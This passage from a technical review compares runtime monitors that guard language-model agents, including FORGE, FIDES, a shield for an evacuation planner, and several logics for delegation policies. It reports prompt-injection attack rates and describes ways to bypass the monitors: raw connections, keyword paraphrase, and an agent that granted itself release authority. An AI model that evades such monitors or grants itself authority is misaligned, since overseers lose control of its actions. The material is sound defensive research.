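| a model preselects the tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
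| FORGE with the provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The provenance policy reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced completion of harmless tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%. Preselecting tools reduced completion by about half as much, although it let through more than three times as many attacks and provides no guarantees about the tools it leaves available.

Refusals can account for the whole drop of 21 percentage points in the success rate. Of the 485 harmless runs with the provenance policy, 151 contained at least one refusal, and 115 of those failed. Those failures make up 24% of the 485 runs, slightly more than the drop, and some of them would have happened anyway. In runs without a refusal, the agent succeeded about 80% of the time.

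The graph's false dependencies are probably one source of the refusals, though Palumbo and colleagues do not divide the refusals by cause. FORGE cannot observe which messages a model used, so it draws an edge from every message the model received. Suppose the vendor's document in the email example contained nothing useful, and the agent sent an outside accountant only what the user had asked it to send. The email would still carry both labels, and the rules would deny it. FORGE also records each new user message as depending on the latest message the user could see, so the user's next instruction can inherit a label from the agent's last reply even if the user ignored that reply.

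Other refusals probably involve real dependencies. Costa and colleagues found that many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the account number has to come from the bill. In an attack, the attacker's account number would come from the bill too, so even a graph with no false edges would not show the policy which account number to trust.

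In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a path in a graph indicates influence. They built 400 scenarios, in half of which untrusted text influenced a sensitive action. A baseline modelled on FIDES treated a path as strong evidence of influence. It raised 106 false alarms and missed 92 real cases. But 40 of the misses came from four agent frameworks on which the baseline flagged nothing, so some of those misses may reflect how the baseline was connected to the frameworks.

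Cai and colleagues' own tool, NeuroTaint, had 16 false alarms and 13 misses. It compares the meaning of the source with that of the action. If they don't match, a language model judges whether the agent would still have acted if the source had been replaced with neutral text. NeuroTaint examines runs after they end, so it does not stop actions, but it could help to review FORGE's refusals.

### Reading less untrusted text

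The 33.2% in the table applies to the FIDES policy on an ordinary agent. FIDES itself also has a planner that puts untrusted results into variables, so the main model can pass them on without reading them. To forward three emails to a colleague, the model only needs the name of the variable that holds them. A second model, with no tools, can summarise the contents. Costa and colleagues measured the difference on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without attacks:

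| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent, with policy | FIDES, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding the text recovered part of the loss in every group except travel, where the policy already allowed most actions and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

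In FIDES, the model does not know the policy, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and lose permission to act. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, an agent that knows the labels and rules and plans around them. Without any human approvals, Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES. It can also ask a person to vouch for a text before the agent reads it. If an email contains ten tasks, the person answers one question instead of approving ten actions. However, any hidden instruction the person overlooks also becomes trusted.

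With several agents, labels also spread to agents that only pass information on. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of this that used random tasks of 20 tool calls and no language models. The simulation measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or came from an agent that already held some. With five working agents and four sensitive calls per task, this share was about 5 percentage points higher when everything went through a central orchestrator than when agents were linked directly.

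Using more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them also reduced the spread of labels. But labels still spread when every agent could talk directly to the agents it needed, and adding direct links gives a monitor more connections to watch. The main agent in the payment run is in the same position as the orchestrator, since every summary eventually reaches it.

### The two conditions of the guarantee

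FORGE guarantees that an action never takes effect if the policy derives a denial for it, provided that two conditions hold:

1. **Complete interception:** every action that the policy covers passes through the monitor before it has any outside effect.
2. **Faithful observation:** the facts correctly describe the relevant events, dependencies, actions and identities.

*Securing AI agents*, a post by sasylabs, the team behind FORGE, similarly separates the requirement that every action go to the monitor from the requirement that the monitor return the right decision. Developers can check each requirement separately, and neither depends on the language model behaving well.

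FORGE intercepts tool calls in the frameworks it supports and web requests made through two common Python libraries. A tool that opened a raw network connection would bypass it. An agent's final reply also bypassed it in the AgentDojo test. With the provenance policy and the repeated request, 10 of 4,745 attacks had a real effect, all in a task where the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel. The benchmark counted the other attacks in the 0.9% as successes although FORGE had blocked the calls.

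Faithful observation is harder to ensure. FORGE handles late records by making the engine wait until its copy of the graph includes the action's whole backward slice. But if an instrumented function starts several tasks that FORGE does not instrument, the slice can be incomplete without the engine detecting it. Memory can cause a similar gap. In one scenario from Cai and colleagues, an agent stores a confidential forecast on one day and copies it into a report three days later. A graph that starts empty each session has no edge between the stored forecast and the report.

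Palumbo and colleagues' argument that extra edges are the safe kind of error, because they can only lead to more blocking, holds for the email policy but not for a policy that requires a dependency. Under the publishing rule, a scan counts as covering an edit if the scan came later in the same conversation, even if it examined a different folder. A false edge between the two would let unchecked code through.

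Some facts also come from a language model. In a test with OpenClaw, one rule stopped an agent from revealing why its owner was unavailable, and a model had to judge whether a reply gave a reason. If the model overlooked a mention of a doctor's appointment, FORGE would apply the rule correctly to a false fact and release the reply.

### Translating written policies

FORGE enforces the Datalog policy, which may differ from the policy the company wrote. τ²-Bench's written policies require agents to make one tool call at a time, but the Datalog versions omit this requirement. About a third of the airline turns with tool calls broke it, with or without FORGE. The Datalog rules for the airline also accept a customer's confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, so a "yes" to changing one booking can count as confirmation for another.

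Palumbo and colleagues tested automatic translation on the airline policy. A language model divided the text into numbered requirements and wrote rules for each. The system then translated the rules back into English, without showing the translator the original text, and compared the two versions. It also revised the rules until they agreed with a model's judgement of every decision in a set of recorded runs, except where that judgement was wrong.

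They produced five translations and tried each in 15 new trials, five on each of three tasks. The handwritten policy succeeded in all 15, as did two of the translations. The worst succeeded in 10. Seven of the eight failures across the five translations were wrongly blocked cancellations, and the main error was in how the conditions fitted together:

```
Written policy:   business class, or booked within 24 hours, or cancelled by the airline,
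                  or (insured, and the customer has a covered reason)
Translation:      the customer has a covered reason, and the booking is eligible
```

The recorded runs contained only three attempted cancellations, all of which broke the policy, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have classified all three correctly. The new trials revealed the error because it caused tasks to fail. An error that made the policy too permissive could have gone unnoticed, since the agent might never have tried an action it wrongly allowed.

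*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) tested translation on a larger scale, with 714 sentences about who may access what. Its system translated 95.7% of them faithfully. A check that translated the rules back into English flagged 10.5% of the sentences for a person to review and caught 26 of the 31 errors. Checks on a policy's structure are much weaker, and in the group's earlier work they caught only 9.2% of the errors the researchers had planted, such as giving access to a patient's whole record instead of just an identifier.

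If translation errors were independent, a policy of 50 sentences would have about an 11% chance of being translated entirely faithfully, and about a 70% chance if the reviewer corrected every error the check caught. Path policies may be harder to translate than these access rules because they must also express order and influence.

*ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based system for agents, recommends mutation tests, in which a tester changes a rule to see whether any test fails. For the airline policy, a tester could have changed the cancellation rule to refuse everyone. The recorded runs would still have passed, showing that the tester should add at least one cancellation that the policy allows.

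## A data channel opened in the middle of a run

FORGE's event graph records what has already influenced an action. Some rules concern where data could go next, and an action can break one without moving any data. For example, an agent that shares a folder with an outside supplier sends nothing, but the supplier can then read whatever another agent later writes there.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a simulated agent that plans medical evacuations for a military staff. The agent reads evacuation requests, chooses landing zones, asks for launch clearance and handles casualties' medical records. It may share a record only with facilities that have a medical-sharing arrangement, and only with authority for that casualty. It can also open a release channel, a one-way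 connection that carries records from one computer system to another.

### The containment rule before and after

The monitor keeps a location graph. Some of its nodes are computer systems, each in a release domain that determines which records it may hold. Casualty records may be in the domains MED and MED_COALITION but not in PARTNER. With one system per domain, a small version of the graph looks like this:

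```
Before:    MED  ──>  MED_COALITION            PARTNER
         (record)

After:     MED  ──>  MED_COALITION  ──>  PARTNER
         (record)
```

The agent has opened a channel from MED_COALITION to PARTNER, and the record has not moved. In words, the containment rule is:

```
for every record that identifies a casualty, and every system that holds it:
    the system is permitted, and
    no forbidden system is reachable from it through traversable systems
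```

A system is traversable if it is one of the organisation's home systems or the endpoint of an open channel. The rule gives different results for the two graphs:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System that holds the record | MED, permitted | MED, permitted |
| Traversable systems | MED, MED_COALITION | MED, MED_COALITION, PARTNER |
| Forbidden system within reach | none | PARTNER, in two steps |
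| Containment rule | satisfied | violated |

"Reachable" has an exact meaning here, taken from a logic called STREL. *A Logic for Monitoring Dynamic Networks of Spatially-distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nenzi, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) defines *p reach q* as true at a node if a path leads from it to a node where *q* holds, and *p* holds at every node on the path before that one. The operator works like "until", but along a path instead of through time. In the containment rule, *p* is "traversable" and *q* is "traversable and forbidden".

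The condition on the nodes along a path matters more in the physical part of the graph, where nodes are places and connections have lengths in kilometres. One rule forbids a landing zone if a path of at most 4 km leads from it to a threat without crossing masking terrain, which shields the aircraft. A zone with a clear 3 km path to a threat breaks the rule. Another zone, 2.5 km from a threat, satisfies the rule because the only route between them crosses masking terrain, although a check based on distance alone would reject both zones.

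### Trying the call on a copy

The graph satisfies the containment rule until the channel opens, so the monitor has to judge the state that the call would produce. Kekatos and colleagues do this with a component they call a shield:

1. The agent proposes a call, and a program outside the model translates it into an event.
2. The shield applies the call's effect to a copy of the monitor's model of the world.
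3. The monitor checks the rules on the copy.
4. If the copy passes, the system carries out the call. Otherwise the shield discards the change and tells the agent which kind of rule failed.

In the example, the copy contains the second graph, so the shield blocks the channel from opening. A monitor that waited for the record to move might be too late. If the channel copied records automatically, the record could move without another call from the agent, so a gate on the agent's calls could not stop it.

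Because the refusal comes early, the rule blocks any channel that a casualty record could travel through, even one the agent intends to use only for supply lists. The agent would have to open that channel from a system that no casualty record can reach.

The method also requires the copy to predict what a call will do. This is easy in a simulation, where the monitor's model is the simulated world itself, but real tools may have effects that the model leaves out. The system can't always test a call by making it and then rolling back, because, as *Atomix* (2026) points out, returning an agent to a checkpoint restores its memory but does not undo an email or a booking.

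*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats local and outside effects differently. It makes file changes in a shadow copy and holds messages in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. In 45 risky workflows, ordinary execution let a forbidden effect through every time. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14 of them, and Cordon stopped all 45. Holding messages back works for a notification at the end of a task, but an agent that needs an answer from outside would have to wait for the check first.

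The real state can also change between the trial and the action. Suppose one agent requests a channel from MED_COALITION to a permitted gateway, while another requests one from the gateway to PARTNER. If the shield tries each call on a copy of the original graph, both pass, but together they connect the record to PARTNER. Checking and carrying out actions one at a time, as Ferrando requires of a gate, would prevent this. Kekatos and colleagues tested only one agent.

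Another safeguard is to check again just before the action. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that refusing after any change can block safe actions. In their example, an agent has read that a data snapshot is ready for release. A routine audit update and a failed validation both change the snapshot's version number, but only the failed validation makes the release unsafe. For the channel, the shield should likewise re-evaluate the containment rule on the current graph instead of refusing because the graph has changed.

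### Why one formula cannot cover every graph

An organisation that already uses MonPoly might want to write the containment rule in metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL). A formula can easily describe a path of a given length:

```
1 step:    channel(a, b)
2 steps:   EXISTS x.     channel(a, x) AND channel(x, b)
3 steps:   EXISTS x, y.  channel(a, x) AND channel(x, y) AND channel(y, b)
```

Joining these lines with "or" covers paths of up to three steps, but a graph may contain a longer one. No other first-order formula solves the problem either. Consider two graphs with the same number of nodes. The first is a large ring of one-way channels with *a* and *b* on opposite sides, and the second is two separate rings with *a* in one and *b* in the other. Whether a first-order formula is true depends only on a limited neighbourhood around each node. If the rings are large enough, all the neighbourhoods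 match, so the formula has the same truth value in both graphs, even though *b* is reachable from *a* only in the first.

Kekatos and colleagues conclude that no single MFOTL formula detects violations of the containment rule on graphs of every size. They only sketch a proof, arguing that temporal operators refer to other moments but do not follow chains of connections within one moment. In *Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules*, Zingg, Krstić and colleagues only conjecture that MFOTL cannot express such chains. Their version of the logic can also compute sums and minimums, which makes a proof harder. For MFOTL without these operations, the sketch looks sound. A formula that worked on every trace would have to work on one whose first event contains the entire graph and whose later events are empty, where the temporal operators add nothing useful.

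Limiting the graph's size removes the obstacle. In a graph with at most *n* nodes, the shortest path between two nodes has at most *n* − 1 steps, so a formula that covers every length up to *n* − 1 is enough. The three lines above would be enough for four systems. They would also cover ancestry among Claude Code's agents under the default limit of three layers of sub-agents, however many agents a run creates. Such a formula still works after a new channel opens, because it is evaluated on the current channels each time.

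A different encoding lists the paths that exist when the run starts. In the first graph, a record in MED can stay there or go to MED_COALITION, so the compiled rule would be:

```
violated if:   forbidden(MED) OR forbidden(MED_COALITION)
```

This condition stays false after the channel opens because the path to PARTNER wasn't on the list. Someone would have to recompile the rule after every change. Kekatos and colleagues consider this a stronger practical argument than the impossibility result, since real graphs are often small. They also acknowledge that the formula with a size limit avoids the problem. For a known, bounded network, the choice of encoding therefore depends on engineering effort.

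### Recursive rules

The impossibility result does not apply to logics with recursion, as Kekatos and colleagues note. FORGE's Datalog rules already follow chains of any length. Havelund and Peled, in *An extension of first-order LTL with rules with application to runtime verification*, add recursive rules to a past-time temporal logic and implement them in the monitor DejaVu. The documentation, Caltech's *DejaVu* (2020), gives an example about threads that create other threads, which fits agents equally well. In words, the rule is:

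```
a is an ancestor of b if
    a was an ancestor of b at the previous event,
    or a creates b at this event,
    or some agent c creates b at this event,
       and a was an ancestor of c at the previous event
```

DejaVu accepts a recursive rule only if each use of the rule in its own definition refers to an earlier event, so the monitor can always compute the rule's new value from stored values.

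The documentation uses the rule to require that a thread report only to its ancestors. For part of the payment run, the monitor would store these pairs:

| Event | New pairs (ancestor, descendant) |
|---|---|
| spawn(main, reviewer) | (main, reviewer) |
| spawn(reviewer, verifier 2) | (reviewer, verifier 2), (main, verifier 2) |
| report(verifier 2, main, findings) | none, and the report is allowed |

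The rule works because a new agent has no descendants yet, so each creation extends a chain at its end. But a channel can also join two existing chains. Suppose a channel opens from the gateway to PARTNER, and then another opens from MED_COALITION to the gateway. The rule would record that MED_COALITION reaches the gateway but not that it reaches PARTNER.

Zingg and colleagues added recursion to VeriMon, the formally verified relative of MonPoly, and one of their formulas handles this order. It has extra cases for a new link that comes before an existing chain or between two existing chains. The formula assumes that each event adds only one link. If one tool call opened both channels at once, the formula would miss the path to PARTNER, so the harness would have to log the openings as separate events with the same timestamp.

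### Computing the chain before the monitor needs it

The harness can also work out ancestry itself and attach the result to each event. When an agent creates another, the harness sets:

```
ancestors(new agent)  =  ancestors(creator)  +  creator
```

Verifier 2 would carry the set {main agent, reviewer}. Checking the rule that nothing below the reviewer may send email then only requires testing whether the reviewer is in the sender's set, which ordinary MFOTL can express. The set never needs updating, because an agent's creator does not change.

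What a system can reach does change. If the harness stores every pair of systems connected by a path, and counts each system as reaching itself, it can update the pairs when a channel opens from *u* to *v*:

```
x reaches y now   =   x reached y before,
                      or (x reached u before  and  v reached y before)
```

This update also handles a channel that joins two chains. Closing a channel is harder, because the stored pair (MED, PARTNER) doesn't show whether another path remains. Datta, Kulkarni and colleagues proved in *Reachability is in DynFO* (2015) that first-order updates are enough for closing too, if the system stores some additional relations. Their proof uses matrix ranks, so most developers would find it easier to search the graph again. Kekatos and colleagues do this by running a shortest-path search for each spatial rule when a call affects the graph.

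They divide the work the same way in their MonPoly tests. One formula flags a call that extends a record's reach towards a partner if nobody authorised that release in the previous 12 hours. MonPoly checks the authorisation and the time limit, but the log must record that the reach has grown.

STREL handles changing connections better than growing call graphs. In the definition by Nenzi and colleagues, the connections can differ at every moment, but the set of locations is fixed. An agent created during a run would need a spare node declared beforehand.

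### Attacks on the evacuation planner

Containment is one of several rules in the evacuation system, which combines spatial, temporal and text checks. Detecting some violations takes all three. For example, an aircraft with a protective medical marking may cross the front line, and other aircraft may carry ammunition, but a marked aircraft may not cross with ammunition on board. The monitor has to store the marking, detect that the aircraft is crossing the line, and find the ammunition in the free text of the load manifest.

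The text check uses a fixed list of keywords, so an attacker could evade it by paraphrasing. A match alone counts only as a presumed violation. The shield passes such cases to a person by default and refuses them in a cautious setting.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine attacks and nine harmless runs for the evacuation planner:

| Checks in use | Attacks not blocked |
|---|---|
| none | 9 of 9 |
| any one kind | 7 of 9 |
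| spatial and temporal | 5 of 9 |
| temporal and text | 4 of 9 |
| spatial and text | 3 of 9 |
| all, default setting | 1 of 9 |
| all, cautious setting | 0 of 9 |

None of these settings refused a harmless run. A simpler guard that checked each call without any history missed six attacks and refused three harmless runs.

The comparison exaggerates the weakness of the spatial and temporal checks, because they rely on the text check to label the records that identify a casualty. When those labels came from another source, the two checks together missed three attacks instead of five. Even with the labels supplied, only the spatial check caught the attack that opened a channel to a forbidden domain.

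Nine attacks are also too few to establish a low miss rate. With no misses in nine, the 95% confidence interval for that rate still extends to about 30%. A second set of tests, for a military supply planner, gave identical results, but its attacks were deliberate copies of the first nine in a different setting.

Kekatos and colleagues then generated 400 scenarios for each planner by varying details such as the available channels, the distances and the timing of approvals. The full combination missed no attacks and refused no harmless runs, while the best pair of checks missed 27.7% of attacks. These figures are from after the repair of a fault that the generated scenarios exposed and the handwritten tests had missed. The shield had looked up approvals for opening a channel under the wrong name, so it refused all 33 legitimate openings. The scenarios still belong to seven families that the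 researchers designed, so the results are weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

The evidence is stronger for the temporal checks than for the spatial ones. MonPoly reported temporal violations at the same six points as the researchers' own monitor. The researchers did not run the spatial checks on an independent engine, although suitable methods exist. For example, Balakrishnan, Paul and colleagues translated STREL formulas into automata that can monitor a system while it runs, and tested them on simulated drones that had to stay in contact with their flock (*Monitoring Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems with Alternating Finite Automata*, 2025).

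The evaluation also included no attacks from outside benchmarks. An earlier study by Kekatos and colleagues replayed attacks from AgentDojo and STAC, but the rules it tested were not about reachability. A rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful AgentDojo attacks, but in only 11.8% of STAC chains. Most STAC detections came at the harmful step itself.

### A language model in the loop

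To test the shield on calls that a model had chosen, Kekatos and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model. When the shield refused a call, the model could plan again. Each condition had 12 episodes:

| | Forbidden state reached without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| with an injected instruction | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| without one | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The shield refused an average of 2.4 calls per episode with an injected instruction and 4.6 without one. Most of the episodes without an injection would never have reached a forbidden state, so the shield interfered with much acceptable work. The experiment shows that the shield can handle calls from a real model, but that model is far weaker than current ones, and the results give no estimate of how often a stronger agent would cause a violation.

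A larger test replaced the model with a scripted planner that had the travel times but not the release rules. After a refusal, it tried another facility or requested the missing authority. Over 400 episodes, the shield reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 77% to zero and the share in which the record was delivered from 100% to 85%. In all 60 episodes without a delivery, no permitted facility was reachable, so failure was the correct outcome. The planner still delivered the record in the other 248 episodes with a refusal, but a language model might not respond to refusals as reliably as a script written to do so.

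In tests aimed at the shield, protection failed when the checks did not cover a tool or the system could not tell who had given an approval.

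## One delegation policy written in each system

An approval protects customer data only if the reviewer gave it at the right time and for the right text. Suppose a company allows a result that depends on customer records to leave the company only if a reviewer approved it after an agent read the records. Most of the systems described so far can express part of this policy, but they give different verdicts on the same run.

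### Two runs with the same log

A coordinator creates a reader and a writer, which work in parallel. The writer later creates a sender. A reviewer is already running and handles requests as they arrive.

```
coordinator                      reviewer (already running)
├─ reader
└─ writer
    └─ sender
```

| Step | Compliant run | Violating run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | coordinator creates reader and writer | coordinator creates reader and writer |
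| 2 | reader reads the customer records | writer sends reviewer an outline of the report |
| 3 | reader sends its findings to writer | reader reads the customer records |
| 4 | writer finishes the report and sends it to reviewer | reviewer approves the outline |
| 5 | reviewer approves the report and tells writer | writer receives the approval and the reader's findings |
| 6 | writer creates sender | writer finishes the report and creates sender |
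| 7 | sender emails the report to a supplier | sender emails the report to a supplier |

In the violating run, steps 3 and 4 are concurrent. The reviewer saw an outline without customer data and could have approved it before the read. If the log happens to list the read first, both runs log the same three relevant events in the same order: read, approve, send.

### Five encodings

The encodings below are the author's own, in simplified notation, and nobody has run them on the tools.

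A sequence monitor reads one merged log. In past-time temporal logic, the condition for sending is:

```
send  →  (NOT ONCE read)  OR  ((NOT read) SINCE approve)
```

This version allows the email if no agent has read the records, or if none has read them since an approval. It allows both runs, so the second verdict is wrong. The error comes from the log, which puts two concurrent events in an arbitrary order.

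SafeTree reads the names of calls but not their answers. An approval therefore has to be a separate call, which the reviewer makes only when it is satisfied. With `Quiet` for any call except Approve and Send, the policy is:

```
start Coordinator : call-sequence
    ( !Records  +  Records Quiet* Approve )*  ( nothing  +  Records Quiet* )
```

After a call to Records, this pattern accepts no Send until there has been an Approve. But neither run is a tree, because the reader and the writer work at the same time. As with the parallel verifiers, the writer's copy of the header would not record the read, so the monitor would accept the email in both runs, and would do so even if nobody had approved it.

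This error occurs because the language covers only nested calls. Grewal and colleagues note that with asynchronous calls, it is unclear even how to state a policy while part of the tree is unfinished. The company could make the coordinator wait for the reader before creating the writer, and make the writer wait for the reviewer. The policy would then accept the order Records, Approve, Send and reject Approve, Records, Send, but the agents could no longer work in parallel.

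Causal Past Logic can refer to what the reviewer had received when it gave its approval:

```
approves  =  (status = approved) AND NOT PREVIOUS (status = approved)

sender may send if
    NOT @Reader(ONCE read)
    OR  @Reviewer(ONCE (approves AND @Reader(ONCE read)))
```

`PREVIOUS` refers to the same agent's last event. The `@Reader` inside `@Reviewer` refers to the reader's latest event visible to the reviewer, not to the sender. In the compliant run, the findings reached the reviewer through the writer, so the read was visible at the approval and the guard was true. In the violating run, none of the reader's events were visible at the approval. The logic treats any condition on an unseen agent as false, so the guard was false and the email was blocked.

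The definition of `approves` must test more than `status = approved` because a status variable keeps its value after the event that set it. Suppose the guard tested only `status = approved`, and the writer later sent the finished report to the reviewer. When the reviewer received it, the status would still be "approved" and the read would now be visible, so the guard would accept an approval that the reviewer never gave. In the code-review example, Bollig has each reviewing agent set its status to "pending" when a new review starts. This policy needs that reset too, because otherwise a second approval in a row would not count as new.

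Language models can write guards of this general kind. Bollig had GPT-6 Astra generate two workflows from short descriptions, three times each. One workflow required a "since" condition inside a remote operator, just as this policy has `ONCE` inside `@Reviewer`. All three final versions of that workflow gave the right result on all 27 possible histories. In one run, the model first put the "since" condition outside the remote operator, where it followed the wrong agent's history, and corrected this after its own tests failed. Unlike this policy, neither workflow nested one agent's view inside another's.

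The guard is right on both runs only if the programmer declares the reader, writer and sender in advance. If the coordinator added a second reader during the run, the guard would miss that agent's read, because the set of participants is fixed, and could allow an unapproved email.

For FORGE, the policy can follow the rule that required a security scan after every edit:

```
Reviewed(a, r)  :-  ExternalSend(a), CustomerRead(r), Approval(v),
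                    Reaches(r, v), Reaches(v, a).
Deny(a)         :-  ExternalSend(a), CustomerRead(r), Reaches(r, a),
                    not Reviewed(a, r).
```

The rules deny an email if a read influenced it and no chain leads from that read through an approval to the email. They give the right verdict in both cases. They also cover any number of readers, because they don't name specific readers, and they check each read separately.

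A published FORGE policy is similar to this one. In the OpenClaw deployment described by Palumbo and colleagues, one agent has information about an unreleased product and may answer an outside client only if a chain leads from a vice president's approval to the answer. The rule does not require the approval to come after the agent retrieved the product data, so an earlier approval would count. It also identifies an approval by the word "approved" in a tool's result, so "not approved" would presumably match too.

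The last encoding uses a first-order monitor such as MonPoly, with ancestor sets supplied by the harness. The fact `under(s, c)` means that agent *c* is an ancestor of agent *s*, and `approve(c)` means that the reviewer approved a result of *c*'s task. The formula for a violation is:

```
send(s) AND under(s, c)
AND ONCE (EXISTS r. read(r) AND under(r, c))
AND NOT ((NOT EXISTS r. (read(r) AND under(r, c))) SINCE approve(c))
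```

This covers readers created later and keeps the coordinator's task apart from other tasks in the same log. It still misses the violating run, because an ancestor set records who created an agent and not what the reviewer had received. The harness could instead supply each event's earlier events, with `before(r, a)` meaning that event *r* happened before event *a*:

```
send(a) AND before(r, a) AND (ONCE read(r))
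AND NOT EXISTS v. (before(v, a) AND ONCE (approve(v) AND before(r, v)))
```

This gives the right verdict on both runs. It is the same rule as FORGE's, except that the harness has already followed the chains. The harness must log an email and its `before` facts at the same time point, or the first line is never true and the monitor reports nothing. Kekatos and colleagues similarly warn that if the facts from one tool call arrive at separate time points, time windows shift without any error message.

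| Encoding | Compliant run | Violating run | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence monitor | allowed | allowed, wrongly | recorded events |
| SafeTree, header copied to each branch | allowed | allowed, wrongly | language |
| Causal Past Logic | allowed | refused | none, but a second reader would exceed the fixed set |
| FORGE | allowed | refused | none |
| First-order, agents' ancestors | allowed | allowed, wrongly | recorded events |
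| First-order, events' ancestors | allowed | refused | none |

### Approving the right text

None of these encodings compares the approved text with the text sent. In the compliant run, the writer could change the report after the approval, and even FORGE would allow the email, because the chain from the read through the approval to the email would still exist. To prevent this, the company could record a hash of the text with each approval and each email, and systems that compare data values could then require the two hashes to match.

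A matching hash would also be enough to refuse the violating run, but the policy needs both the hash and the order. Suppose the writer gets two letters approved in advance, one accepting a loan application and one declining it. It then reads the customer's records and sends the letter that fits. The reviewer approved the exact text, but the choice of letter reveals something about the records, and nobody reviewed that choice.

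The monitor must also check who gave the approval. In one test by Kekatos and colleagues, the agent had access to the operation that grants release authority, so it granted itself the authority and released the record. The temporal rule accepted this because it checked that an authority existed but not who had issued it. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by recording the issuer and ignoring authorities that the agent gave itself. With several agents, the writer could instead create a helper to approve its report. A rule could use ancestor sets to reject an approval from any agent below the writer.

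Palumbo and colleagues designed FORGE to check identities in the policy engine instead of in the agent's own program, so that a compromised program cannot invent an identity. FORGE accepts a certificate, a login token or an API key, and rejects requests whose credentials it can't verify.

### The seven cases side by side

| Case | Shape of history | Agents created mid-run | Changing connections | Data values | Blocks or reports | Must observe |
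|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service compositions (Dynamo, ALBERT) | one workflow's sequence | no, but a new service can replace a partner | partner's address can change | yes | Dynamo blocks on pre-conditions, otherwise both report | messages between workflow and partners |
| Tool-call sequences (Agent-C, MonPoly) | one sequence | MonPoly only | only if the log records them | yes | Agent-C blocks, MonPoly reports | tool calls, arguments and results |
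| Microservice calls (SafeTree) | tree | yes, if of a named kind | no | names only | prototype reports | every request and response, with the header |
| Message-passing agents (ZipperGen) | partial order | no | no | yes | chooses the next branch | every agent's events, with clocks on all messages |
| New processes (RIARC) | a sequence per process or group | yes | not tracked | depends on the monitors | reports | each process's creation and events |
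| Dependency graphs (FORGE) | partial order | yes | only after they influence an event | yes | blocks | every event and what it may depend on |
| Changing networks (Kekatos and colleagues) | one sequence and a graph of connections | not tested | yes | yes | blocks | tool calls and their effects on the network |

The delegation policy needs both a partial order and agents created mid-run, and only FORGE's row has both. But unlike the containment rule in the evacuation system, the FORGE rules above do not restrict where records could go next.

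### When part of the run belongs to another company

The last column assumes that one organisation can observe the whole run. Suppose the company hires its writer from another firm, and the writer creates the sender on that firm's computers. The findings leave the company when the reader sends them to the writer, so the policy should apply to that message as well as to the later email. A gate on the company's side can hold the message until a reviewer approves the findings, but it cannot control what the writer does with them afterwards.

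If the reader is the outside agent instead, for example because another firm stores the customer records, the company's monitor receives the findings but no event for the read. Every encoding blocks the email if the monitor has no evidence of an approval, but permits it if the monitor has no evidence of a read. FORGE treats a fact it can't derive as false, and Causal Past Logic does the same for conditions on an unseen agent. It would be safer for the company's harness to label every reply from the outside reader as customer data.

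The company could also ask the other firm for its records and join them to its own. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines a request header for this kind of joining, called `traceparent`:

```
00 - 4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736 - 00f067aa0ba902b7 - 01

version, identifier of the whole trace, identifier of the caller's request, flags
```

If the outside writer passes the trace identifier on and its firm shares its records, the company can attach the writer's calls to its own graph. However, the header has no signature, and a receiver may change it before passing it on. A service that can't parse the version should start a new trace, which breaks the link. The caller can set a flag to show that it may have recorded the request, but the receiver decides what to record. W3C treats the flags only as recommendations because of abuse, faulty callers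 and differences in load. A sample of requests is often enough to diagnose a fault, but a check of a path policy can give the wrong answer if the records are missing a single read.

A companion header, `tracestate`, holds up to 32 entries from different tracing systems. It would be a poor place to store approvals because each system has only one entry, which it overwrites if the request returns to it. Also, when the header gets too long, a system removes large entries first and then the oldest ones, which are at the end.

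In 2023, W3C published a candidate update that adds advice on generating the identifiers and a flag that marks random ones. Neither shows whether a record is true. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) requires the group to seek security and privacy reviews of its specifications, but the header is still meant for following and debugging requests.

Protocols for communication between agents focus on the task and its result. Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol in 2025, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. An agent that delegates a task through the protocol receives status updates, messages and finished work. By design, the agent doing the work does not have to reveal its tools or internal steps, so the company might never learn that the writer created a sender. Version 0.3 lets a provider sign its "agent card", the description of what an agent offers. The signature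 helps establish who published the card, but it does not show what the agent did in a particular run.

Access tokens come closer to a delegation record. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, defines a token that can name the current actor and, nested inside, the earlier ones:

```
on behalf of:  the company
actor:         sender
    earlier:       writer
        earlier:       coordinator
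```

The standard allows access decisions to use only the current actor and the token's main fields, and includes earlier actors for information only. A rule such as "nothing that the writer created may send email" would need to use those earlier actors. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth with credentials that link an agent to the person who authorised it and limit what it may do. These credentials record the agent's permissions but not the calls it went on to make.

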